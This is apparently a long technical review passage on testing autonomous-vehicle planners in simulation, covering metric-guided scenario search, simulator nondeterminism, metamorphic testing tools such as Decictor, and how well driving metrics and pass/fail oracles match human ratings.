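| A pedestrian crosses the road | Autoware Mini | the ego vehicle is moving less than 1 m from the pedestrian |
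| A slower car cuts in | Autoware Mini | time to collision (TTC) falls below 0.5 s |
| Lane change on a highway | FrenetiX | distance to another vehicle falls below 0.5 m, or the ego vehicle misses its goal by more than 2 m |

The paper gives no unit for the first limit, but it is probably in metres. None of these rules requires contact, so the "failures" the search finds include near misses. The rule about the goal prevents FrenetiX from passing by standing still. In the pedestrian scenario, a vehicle that has stopped close to the pedestrian doesn't fail, which seems right for an emergency stop.

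A search can also use several metrics at once. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, test the planner of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They guide their search with

score = ω₀ × average distance to the other vehicle + ω₁ × average distance from the lane centre + ω₂ × average heading error

Heading error is the angle between the vehicle's direction and the lane's. Danger tends to rise as the first quantity falls and as the other two rise, so ω₀ needs the opposite sign from the other weights for the score to change consistently with danger. The researchers set the weights by trial, so the search tool has the same problem as the planner it tests.

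Three separate checks decide whether a run fails: one for collisions, one for standing still too long, and one for not completing the mission, such as reaching the destination or making an emergency stop. In 20,635 tests, the tool found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes. At least 407 of the 520 behaviours had causes that involve no collision, so a crash check alone would have missed most of them.

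In one of these cases, the planner had to cross several lanes to reach its destination. It accepts a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are at most 3.8 metres apart. Here they were 3.88 metres apart, so the vehicle never changed lanes and came to a permanent stop. A vehicle waiting in its lane usually stays well clear of other road users, so a search guided by minimum distance alone would not have been steered towards this case.

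The evidence that the score helps is modest. In nine hours, the full tool found ten distinct bugs and a purely random search found four. A version that kept the systematic scenarios but dropped the guided search found seven. The three-bug difference between this version and the full tool could be partly luck, and this version was still finding new bugs after the full tool had stopped finding any.

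### Searching too close to the crash

A search that always follows the smallest distance can get stuck because it keeps the scenarios that came nearest to a crash, makes new ones from them, and soon has a population of near-copies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, observed this in AV-Fuzzer, whose crashes over 100 consecutive steps were mostly of one type. Early on, it had discarded scenarios that could have led to other types of crash because the vehicles weren't yet close enough.

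Their alternative has two stages. The first looks for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. It scores a scenario by counting its conflicts, however mild. To create more, it looks for vehicles that reach the same place up to 15 seconds apart and changes the other vehicle's speed by 1 m/s so that they arrive closer together.

After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn one of them into a crash. If Δt is the time between the two arrivals in a conflict, the score is

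score = average of (3 − Δt) over all conflicts + (3 − smallest Δt)

A scenario with a single conflict at 0.5 seconds scores 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Adding two milder conflicts, at 2 and 2.5 seconds, lowers the score to about 3.8 because the first term is an average. Unlike the first stage, which favours many conflicts, the second stage therefore favours a few severe ones.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with two other search tools, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, by testing Apollo on a straight road. Each tool had 1,600 simulations per run, and the table gives averages over three runs. The last two rows show results for reduced versions of Chen and colleagues' method.

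| Method | Crashes | Types of crash |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 310 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many crashes as the two-stage method but fewer than half as many types. The fourth row is the best evidence that the first stage helps, since without it the method found four fewer types of crash. But MOSAT also searches by closeness to a crash and still found nine types, apparently because it changes several manoeuvres together. It found its first crash after 7 simulations, compared with 12 for the two-stage method. How a search changes its scenarios may therefore matter about as much as the metric that guides it. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted crashes into types, which they did by the vehicles' paths and manoeuvres.

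### One scenario, two simulators

A search guided by a metric can also find failures that occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, in most earlier comparisons, testers could not reproduce one simulator's results in another.

Sorokin and colleagues measured the problem by running 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator. For Autoware Mini, the fast one supplies the exact positions of all obstacles and simplifies how the vehicle moves, while the detailed one simulates lidar and physics. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. (The paper gives the higher figure to Autoware Mini, but its precision and recall figures fit only if the higher figure belongs to FrenetiX.)

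Most of this agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, which was fewer than one in ten of the scenarios where at least one reported a failure.

*SimFusion* deals with this by learning where the simulators agree. It runs a new scenario in the fast simulator only if a trained model predicts at least an 80% chance that the two will agree, and otherwise uses the detailed one. With this method, Sorokin and colleagues found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as with the detailed simulator alone in the same amount of time. However, when they took a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed.

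### When the same test gives different results

Even a single simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA, using the TransFuser++ autopilot and changing nothing between runs. The results differed in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In a lighter simulator, MetaDrive, they differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though with a different and much simpler driving program.

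The researchers counted how often each run broke each of the benchmark's rules, so a scenario with one red-light violation in some runs and two in others is among the 96. The 43.6% is therefore not the share of tests that switched between pass and fail. Still, collisions with other vehicles varied more than almost any other kind of violation. In one scenario, a car sometimes overtook the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes cut in from behind and caused a mild one. The study's version of CARLA also has a known fault in its collision detection, which makes even the crash check less objective than it looks.

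In nearly every CARLA scenario, the runs began to differ within the first three simulator readings, which suggests that the differences come from how CARLA sets up a scenario. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had earlier found that paths in CARLA vary more after a collision and when the computer is heavily loaded.

Repeated runs of the same test can differ even when the planner is deterministic. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the planners in Apollo and Autoware always give the same output for the same input. But the modules of a driving system run in parallel, and small differences in timing change which messages the planner has received when it makes a decision. In 187 of 6,158 scenarios, a crash appeared or disappeared when the test was repeated. In one of these, Apollo crashed in 4 of 20 runs. At that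 rate, a tester needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of seeing the crash at least once.

This noise limits what testers can learn from comparing two paths. The simulator in the 2019 study apparently gave the same result on repeated runs, since 42 mutants produced identical paths in the scenario with the oncoming car. In CARLA, where all 220 scenarios varied between runs, a threshold of 0 would be useless because a tester could rerun the unchanged planner, find a difference, and wrongly conclude that the scenario covers every weight.

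Suppose the original planner's minimum distance ranges from 2.0 to 2.6 metres over ten runs. If a mutant's minimum distance is 2.4 metres in a single run, the mutation may have had no effect. If the mutant's ten runs range from 3.1 to 3.6 metres, the changed weight clearly matters. Laurent and colleagues apply statistical tests to repeated runs in their 2023 study for this reason. They also use heuristics to keep the computation manageable, because ten runs of 43 planners in ten scenarios require 4,300 simulations instead of 430.

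Noise also affects a guided search. A search that keeps the runs with the lowest minimum distances will tend to keep runs that came out low by chance, and then build new scenarios from them. *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2021 poster from the National Institute of Informatics, where several of the 2019 researchers worked, lists handling this noise during test generation as a separate research problem.

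Huai and colleagues avoid the noise by recording the messages that reach the planner during a full simulation, then replaying them to the planner alone. This reproduced all 658 crash failures they studied, every time, and took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the full scenarios. But the replay is open-loop, so an engineer who changes a weight still needs a closed-loop test, with its noise, to confirm that the change prevents the crash.

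## Can a planner be tested by checking that its choices are consistent?

Laurent and colleagues kept the scenario fixed and changed the planner. A tester can instead run the same planner on two versions of a scenario, if there is reason to expect a certain relationship between the two paths. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It requires only a rule that relates one run to another, so the tester doesn't have to define the right path. Rules that hold in traffic are hard to find, however, and a planner can obey such a rule and still drive badly.

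### A rule that connects two outputs

Suppose a program computes sines, and a tester doesn't know the sine of 1.234. The tester does know that for every x

sin(π − x) = sin x

so the program should give the same output for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. If it returns 0.944 for one and 0.951 for the other, at least one output is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. It describes how to make the second input from the first and how the two outputs should compare. The outputs don't have to be equal. For example, if a search for hotels in Sydney returns 1,671 results, nobody knows whether that is the right number, but the same search with a price limit should return a subset of those results.

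A broken relation means that something is wrong, but satisfying the relation is only weak evidence that a program is correct. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the sine relation, and so does one that returns twice the sine.

In the earlier cyclist example, a tester may not know whether the planner should wait or pass. But if someone adds a bench on the far pavement and the planner changes its choice, the tester has good reason to look for a fault.

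### Adding obstacles that should not matter

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an automated test of Apollo's planning. Its tool, also called Decictor, starts from a scenario in which Apollo reaches its destination and a person has confirmed that it took the best path. The tool then adds traffic cones or vehicles where they shouldn't change the best path, and checks whether Apollo still takes it. The simulator gives Apollo the exact position of every object, so a failure to detect a cone can't explain a change of path.

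To place a new vehicle, Decictor works in two-second steps. It calculates the area the vehicle could reach in the next step, then subtracts the area the ego vehicle covers in that time on its original path. It also subtracts the areas the other vehicles need, because disturbing them could affect the ego vehicle indirectly. The new vehicle may go anywhere in the remaining area. Decictor can later remove or replace the objects it added, but it never changes the original ones.

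Two acceptable paths will rarely match to the centimetre, so the comparison has to allow some drift. Decictor divides the map into squares with 2-metre sides and lists the squares that each path passes through:

similarity = number of squares in both paths / number of squares in at least one path

Decictor reports a case if the similarity between the two paths is 0.6 or less. If both paths pass through the same number of squares, they must share more than three quarters of them to avoid a report. The ego vehicle can therefore spend nearly 25 metres of a 100-metre route in the wrong lane without being reported, or nearly 100 metres of a 400-metre route.

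The comparison also ignores time, so a vehicle that stops for ten seconds for no reason and then continues along the same path has a similarity of 1. Nearly identical paths can also get a low similarity, because a path that runs along the edge of a row of squares can land in the next row after a shift of a few centimetres.

Decictor discards runs in which Apollo crashes or fails to reach its destination, because other tools already find those. Every case it reports would therefore pass a crash check.

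To find such cases, Decictor keeps the changed scenarios that affected Apollo most and changes them further. It measures the effect by the average distance between the new and original paths, plus a statistical measure of how much the speeds, accelerations and directions differ. Cheng and colleagues also tried guiding the search by the similarity of the squares, but that version found 35.0 cases, no more than a version that chose scenarios at random. This is probably because similarity changes only when the vehicle enters a different square, so it gives the search as little guidance as a crash check does.

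### What Decictor found

The table gives totals for six starting scenarios, averaged over ten repetitions of four hours each. BehAVExplor is an existing tool that searches for safety violations.

| Method | Cases reported | Cases that all reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Random search with Decictor's placement rules | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Random search without placement rules | 16.7 | 9.5 |

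The best of the methods compared with Decictor found 35.4 cases, but it places obstacles by the same rules as Decictor and lacks only the guided search. BehAVExplor found the most cases of the seven existing tools. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with these tools may not be entirely fair, because they were built to find crashes and other safety violations.

The last column, which matters more to a tester, counts only the cases in which all the researchers agreed, after reviewing them, that the new path was worse. About 61% of Decictor's cases met this standard. In the lane-following scenario all 9.0 did, but in another scenario only 1.1 of 5.8 did. Requiring unanimity is strict, so some of the rejected cases may be real faults. But the reviewers had also developed the tool and knew what it was supposed to find.

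In one case, Decictor put two obstacles near the exit of a junction. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the ego vehicle 2.1 metres, but Apollo treated the lane as blocked and used the one next to it. In another, a slow vehicle appeared some distance ahead. Apollo predicted that it would stay where it was and gave up a lane change that was still possible. The slow vehicle had moved on by the time the ego vehicle arrived.

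About two thirds of the cases came from how Apollo handles stationary obstacles. It overestimated how far their effect reached (29%), incorrectly estimated the space between two of them (28%), or kept more distance from them than necessary (10%). Developers can use this breakdown, which a crash count would not provide.

### Who decides that a change is harmless?

Cheng and colleagues checked their placement rules by replaying the original path in the changed scenarios. The ego vehicle could still follow that path to its destination in 97.9% of these scenarios, compared with about 70% with unrestricted random changes.

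But a path can remain possible and no longer be the best choice. In the junction case, a vehicle centred in the lane has 70 centimetres to spare on each side, more than the half metre that the researchers treat as safe. Still, cones on a real road often mark roadworks, and a careful driver might well prefer an empty lane next to them.

The researchers concede that it may be impossible, even in theory, to ensure that a change does not affect the best path. They compare their method to attacks on image classifiers, which alter a picture slightly and assume that it still shows the same thing. Stricter placement rules help only up to a point. With a step longer than two seconds, more of the changes leave the original path open, but the new vehicles are less relevant to the ego vehicle and the search finds fewer cases.

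Motion prediction researchers have instead tried asking people which road users matter. For *CausalAgents* (2022), labellers watched traffic scenes and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver. They were told that this judgement is "inherently subjective" and that they should mark a road user when in doubt. *ControlledShifts* (2026) still uses these labels. It removes the unmarked road users from a scene, which ideally should not change a model's prediction for the ego vehicle.

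*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out two problems with the labels. People overlook indirect effects, such as when a distant car makes a nearer one brake. And removing several road users together may make a difference even if removing each one alone does not. Decictor deals with part of the first problem by keeping new vehicles out of the way of existing ones. The second is harder to rule out, because a row of cones beside a lane looks like a closure even though a single cone means little.

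Human review after the test is the best available answer, and it takes much less work than judging every run. At about 78 seconds per scenario, Decictor can process about 1,100 scenarios in one repetition of the experiment, while people have to confirm six paths at the start and look at about 64 cases at the end. But disputed cases are then decided by human opinion, which the relation was meant to replace.

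### Rules that require a change

Some relations require the planner to respond. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) collected 13 relations from earlier work and used them to test InterFuser in CARLA. The relations fall into three groups.

| What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Adds a pedestrian or a vehicle ahead, or a pedestrian at the roadside, or changes the scene to night or rain | Speed falls by at least 20% |
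| Changes the fog, or switches between sun and rain | Steering angle stays within 1 degree |
| While the ego vehicle is avoiding an obstacle, changes the speed, size or position of the ego vehicle, changes the speed or size of the obstacle, or adds road users | Steering angle stays within 1 degree |

Suppose InterFuser drives along a street at 10 m/s. In a second run with a pedestrian ahead, it should drive at no more than 8 m/s, so if it drives at 9 m/s, it breaks the relation by 1 m/s. The tool first aligns the two runs in time, because a vehicle that slows down reaches each point later. It then averages the excess speed over the part of the run where the pedestrian is close enough to matter.

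The tool also uses the size of the excess to guide a search. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of changes, and combines members of the two to make tests. It scores each scenario or change by the largest violation in any test that includes it. The tool can then try a promising change, such as adding a pedestrian at a certain distance, on other streets.

With 200 simulations per run, this method found on average 83% more distinct violations of the speed rules than an ordinary genetic algorithm, and 87% more than random search. The absolute numbers are small, however. At medium settings for how severe and how different the violations had to be, it found 3.8 per run, compared with 1.8 for the genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. Results for the third group were similar. No method found a violation of the weather rules for steering, possibly because InterFuser copes well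 with weather.

Three safety engineers then rated the 50 most severe violations. Their average agreement that a case involved a safety risk was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is decent evidence that the worst violations matter, but the engineers saw only violations, with the relevant moments marked. The evidence would be stronger if they had also rated ordinary runs without being told which runs were violations.

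Some of the relations are doubtful driving rules. A planner that already drives slowly through a narrow street by day has no reason to go another 20% slower at night. A wider obstacle may require a wider swerve, and the relation allows only one degree of steering for it. Yousefizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong or overly strict relation can cause false alarms, and they adjusted their thresholds in a pilot experiment. They argue that relations can find undesirable behaviour without being complete or perfect. That is a fair reason to use them to decide which runs to inspect, but not to fail a planner automatically.

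They also criticize Decictor for covering few kinds of scenario and only one relation. They are right, but the narrowness has a benefit, because Decictor compares each path with one that a person has approved for that particular scenario. A rule that covers every street at night will be wrong on some of them.

Traffic law is another possible source of relations, and a better basis for them than the tester's intuition. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and asks three experts whether each relation matches its rule. But a rule that requires drivers to slow down near a school may not specify by how much.

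### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

A planner that can handle a difficult situation should also handle an easier version of it. Testers often assume this when they test only the hardest cases. Li and colleagues checked whether it is true of eight autopilots.

One test counts as easier than another if every safe path in the harder test is also safe in the easier one. In the merges and junctions described earlier, a test is easier when the approaching car is farther away or there is more free road ahead. An autopilot that merges safely in front of a car 45 metres away should also do so when the car is 60 metres away.

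Five of the eight autopilots broke this rule. The table shows how often each one had a safety failure after passing a harder test, as a share of all its tests in that type of scenario. The last row includes the autopilots that come with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL.

| Autopilot | Type of scenario | Safety failures on easier tests |
|---|---|---|
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |
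| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| InterFuser | Merge | 1.7% |
| Autoware, CARLA, LGSVL | All four types | None found |

The five include all four end-to-end systems but only one of the four modular ones. Li and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee this kind of consistency in an end-to-end system, because nobody explicitly designs its decisions.

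In the same types of scenario, all five except LMDrive failed more often around the point where going first becomes possible. Testers know to look there, but failures when there is plenty of room can occur anywhere. Finding them requires testing the easy cases too, and there are far more of those.

This relation is also harder to dispute than Decictor's, because a larger gap in the traffic cannot justify a crash, whereas a row of cones may justify a lane change.

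Excessive caution is less clearly a fault. In 12.7% of the merge tests, Apollo waited when it could safely have gone first. Waiting endangers nobody directly, but it delays the drivers behind. A developer may still prefer a planner that waits too often to one that waits too rarely.

LMDrive provides a clearer example. Starting at the entrance to a merge, it merged in front of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The gap in front of the first car was the same in both tests, so if it was large enough in the first test, it was also large enough in the second, although one could defend the extra caution because a mistake would now involve three vehicles instead of two.

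An even simpler relation is that compass direction should not affect the result. Li and colleagues found earlier that an autopilot can pass a test and then fail it when they rotate the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, keeping all distances and speeds the same. Such a difference is hard to justify, but a tester should repeat both runs to rule out simulator noise before attributing it to the planner.

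### Restarting a test halfway

A similar relation, which Li and colleagues call determinacy, concerns a single run. If an autopilot drives safely from start to finish, it should also succeed when the test starts partway through, with every vehicle where it was at that point in the original run.

CARLA's autopilot made inconsistent choices at a junction with yield signs. The ego vehicle started 11.05 metres from the conflict point at 5.0 m/s, with another car 27.6 metres away. It accelerated, crossed first, and stopped safely behind a stationary vehicle. After the first 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated less and the cars collided.

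None of the eight autopilots was consistent in this way when accelerating, and only LGSVL's autopilot was consistent when braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started a test at 27.5 m/s than when it reached that speed while braking from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

These differences may reflect a problem with the test more than with the planner. A restart reproduces the vehicle's position and speed, but not necessarily its acceleration or the planner's earlier decisions. A vehicle that is already braking keeps slowing down, while one at the start of a test first has to react. At 27.5 m/s, a vehicle covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a short delay could account for most of the gap.

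A tester can't assume that one successful run covers every situation the vehicle passed through, and has to test at least some of them separately.

### Consistently bad driving

The three autopilots that never failed an easier test after passing a harder one were not good drivers. At junctions with traffic lights, LGSVL's autopilot had safety failures from all four starting positions that Li and colleagues tried, however much room it had. Autoware, as described earlier, never changed lanes in any configuration. An autopilot that never changes lanes can't succeed at a hard lane change and then fail an easy one, so it is always consistent, like the program that returns 0 for every sine.

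Decictor is partly protected against this because it starts from a path that a person has approved and requires every run to reach the destination. Matching that path therefore means matching good driving, and a planner that never sets off fails before any paths are compared. If Apollo drives badly in a proposed starting scenario, the person who rejects the path has found a fault without needing a relation. However, this can't reveal bad driving in a kind of scenario that nobody thought to start from.

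Comparing two versions of the same system avoids part of the problem. A developer who updates a planner first needs to know whether it has become worse, rather than whether it is good. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for scenarios in which one version breaks a relation much more severely than the other. The relation is needed because a difference in behaviour alone does not show which version drives better. If the old version slows from 10 to 7 m/s for a pedestrian and the new one only to 9 m/s, the update deserves attention. If both slow only to 9 m/s, there is no difference for the search to report, even though both versions break the relation.

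According to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), testers often use metamorphic relations as a separate check at the end and rarely use the results to choose the next scenarios. Decictor and the two searches by Yousefizadeh and colleagues are exceptions. Crash and progress checks are still needed alongside metamorphic relations, because a planner that hits the same parked car with and without an extra cone down the road would pass a consistency check.

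## Do the metrics agree with human judgement, and how are pass marks set?

Comparing runs with each other can't show that any of them is good, so testers need a standard from outside the planner, and human judgement is the obvious candidate. If people rate the driving lower whenever a metric gets worse, the metric probably measures something that matters. Ratings can also help testers choose thresholds, the values at which a pass becomes a fail. On an empty road, people's ratings agree fairly well with metrics of lane position. The main study comparing ratings with metrics did not test minimum distance.

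### Metrics borrowed from research on human drivers

Researchers have long measured how well people drive, for example after too little sleep or while talking on the phone. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella collected the metrics from this research to see if they also work for automated vehicles. They read 2,270 abstracts, selected 281 papers, and found 126 metrics. Speed was the most common. The standard deviation of lateral position, which shows how much a car weaves in its lane, appeared in 90 papers.

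They could test only 26 of the 126 metrics. Their simulator, made by the online school Udacity, has one car and no other traffic, so they had to drop time headway and the distances to other vehicles and pedestrians.

The driver in the simulator was DAVE-2, a neural network from Nvidia that steers using camera images. For each of three tracks, the researchers also made a mutant of DAVE-2 that drove visibly worse. They recruited 63 people with driving licences, mostly students and researchers, and showed each of them 11 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Five clips showed the original network, five showed the mutant, and one showed a crash, to check that the person was paying attention. Participants rated the driving from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent).

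On average, only about five people rated each clip, and they did not agree very well. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4 for most sets of clips, which is conventionally called "fair" agreement. The researchers dropped two sets with lower agreement and kept 96 clips.

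### Which metrics matched the ratings

The table shows how six of the metrics correlated with the average ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fall exactly linearly as the metric rises, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Metric | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
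| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Mean acceleration | +0.64 | −0.24 | −0.23 | +0.28 |
| Mean steering angle | −0.55 | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Maximum speed | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.03 | +0.11 |

Mean distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation with the human ratings. The correlation of −0.64 means that it accounts for about 41% of the variation in the ratings, which is good for a single metric when agreement between the raters is only fair.

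Of the 26 metrics, 25 had a statistically significant correlation on at least one track. The exception was maximum speed, which the simulator caps. This sounds more impressive than it is, because a useless metric has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. Only 13 metrics had a significant correlation across all tracks together. (One of these, the standard deviation of lane position, has a correlation of +0.38 overall but a negative one on every track, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.)

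For some metrics, the correlation with human ratings changed sign between tracks. People gave lower ratings when the mean steering angle was higher on the lake track, but higher ratings on the jungle track. Steering angles in this simulator run from −25 to +25 degrees, so the mean may mostly reflect which way the road bends. A threshold set on one track would fail the driving people rated higher on the other.

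The success of lane position is not very surprising, because DAVE-2 had learned to follow the centre of the road and, with no other traffic, the viewers had little else to judge. The result supports using lane deviation to test lane keeping, but in traffic people might care much more about the gap to a cyclist.

### How to learn thresholds from good and bad driving

Jahangirova and colleagues also developed a method for setting thresholds. Their oracle divides the track into short stretches and passes a stretch only if every metric is within its threshold:

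pass if m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ

Each m is a metric that rises as driving gets worse, and each t is its threshold. The inequality is reversed for metrics that fall as driving gets worse.

The method needs one driver that everyone accepts as good and a set of mutants. The tester first decides on how many stretches the oracle may fail the good driver. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then finds the thresholds that catch the mutants on as many stretches as possible. The paper illustrates this with invented values:

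| Driver | Stretch | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Mutant | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Mutant | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the tester allows no false alarms, each threshold is the highest value that the original reaches, which gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mutant exceeds the first and third thresholds on stretch 1, so the oracle catches it there. On stretch 2, it stays within all three. (The paper's text says the alarm is on stretch 2, but its table shows stretch 1.)

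If the tester accepts a false alarm on stretch 2, the thresholds only have to fit the original's driving on stretch 1, so they fall to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The oracle then catches the mutant on both stretches. Accepting a false alarm on stretch 1 instead would lower only the first threshold, to 0.4, and catch nothing more.

Jahangirova and colleagues call the first choice optimal, but the extra detection on stretch 2 is doubtful, because none of the mutant's values there is higher than the original's. By these metrics, the mutant drives at least as well as the original on that stretch. The method assumes that a mutant drives badly everywhere, so it can set the thresholds so low that good driving fails.

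### What the learned thresholds caught

To test the method, the researchers made 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of another network, Chauffeur, and ran them on the lake track. Of the 100 mutants, 39 crashed or crossed a line. The other 61 did neither, so a crash check would pass them all. They learned thresholds from DAVE-2 and its 28 remaining mutants, then applied the thresholds to Chauffeur and its 33 remaining mutants. The table shows some of the 28 combinations the researchers tried.

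| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| 2 | 7% | 0% | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| 6 | 11% | 43% | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 24 of 33 (73%) |

The oracle in the third row can't distinguish the original Chauffeur from the mutants over a whole lap, even though its result looks like the best. It uses two metrics, variation in braking and the largest distance from the lane centre, and it caught every mutant with 7% false alarms. False alarms are counted per stretch of road, and the original Chauffeur failed on two stretches. A mutant counts as caught if it fails on a single stretch, so by that rule the oracle would also have caught the original Chauffeur.

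The last row is better evidence. With seven metrics, the oracle passed the original Chauffeur everywhere and still caught 24 of the 33 mutants, none of which a crash check would have caught. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results for every combination. A tester who had chosen a combination that gave no false alarms for DAVE-2 would have had false alarms on 39% of stretches with Chauffeur. Thresholds learned from one good driver may partly describe that driver's habits.

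The human ratings also had little influence on these oracles. To avoid overlapping metrics, the researchers ranked 23 by how much independent variation each explains and took the top few. Mean distance from the lane centre, which matched human judgement best, ranked 22nd, and none of the oracles in the table used it. Three of the seven metrics in the last row had no significant correlation with the ratings across all tracks. Nobody rated the 61 mutants, so some of the nine that escaped detection may have driven well.

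### Do people share a simulator's verdict?

Many simulator tests of lane keeping use a simple oracle that fails a run if the car leaves its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, checked whether people agree with it. Fifty people watched simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual reality headset, some from outside the car and some from the driver's seat, and rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The drives were simulated in BeamNG.tech and CARLA, with and without obstacles on the road.

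People generally rated the passed runs as safer. In a random pair of one passed run and one failed run, the passed run has the higher rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, so the pass/fail verdicts and the ratings agree in general but often differ in individual cases.

Obstacles explain some of the difference. Among failed runs, people felt clearly less safe when there were obstacles, but the oracle's verdict is the same whether a car drifts onto empty grass or into a barrier. One participant called a run unsafe but not very unsafe, because driving on the grass threatened nobody. Among passed runs, obstacles had no clear effect on how safe people felt.

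The oracle can also pass dangerous driving. In one CARLA run, the car drove through a red light but stayed in its lane, so the oracle passed the run.

The study has some weaknesses. Of the 50 participants, 37 were computer scientists. Each person rated about 14 runs, but the statistical tests treat all the ratings as independent, so the very small reported p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

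Testers still use this oracle. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) used it to sort 6,122 simulated tests, partly because many other researchers use it.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Another approach is to have people rate a few possible paths in advance and then score a planner by how close it comes to them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how Waymo does this for a set of rare and difficult situations from real driving:

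1. A person finds the moment when the vehicle has to make an important decision.
2. A model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and software narrows them down to about a dozen.
3. Trained raters choose three, including at least one good one.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor progress. They can take off more if a path has several faults.

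The Rater Feedback Score compares the planner's path with each rated path after 3 and 5 seconds. Let r be the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by its limit and the lengthwise error divided by its limit. Then

score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

The planner gets the full rating if it is within both limits, and a rapidly falling share of the rating otherwise. At 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. They shrink to half these values at very low speeds. The best score from the three rated paths counts at each of the two times. The final score is the average of these two scores, but never less than 4.

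This handles one weakness of comparing a planner with a single human driver, since waiting behind a cyclist and passing with plenty of room can both score well. But the limits are loose enough that a dangerous path can still score well. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 40 km/h, and the raters give 10 points to a path that passes a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres after 3 seconds. A planner that leaves half a metre is 1 metre off, exactly at the limit, so it also gets 10 points if it is back on the rated path by 5 seconds. A planner that is 1.5 metres off touches the cyclist. If it is also back on the rated path by 5 seconds, it gets 3.2 points at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, for a score of 6.6, which is above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe path.

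Something similar happens with real planners. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) shows a planner that scored a perfect 10 even though it did not yield to a cyclist and the human driver did. The raters were partly at fault, because they had given 10 points to a path that did not yield either. Another planner scored 10 for a path that headed for the edge of the road.

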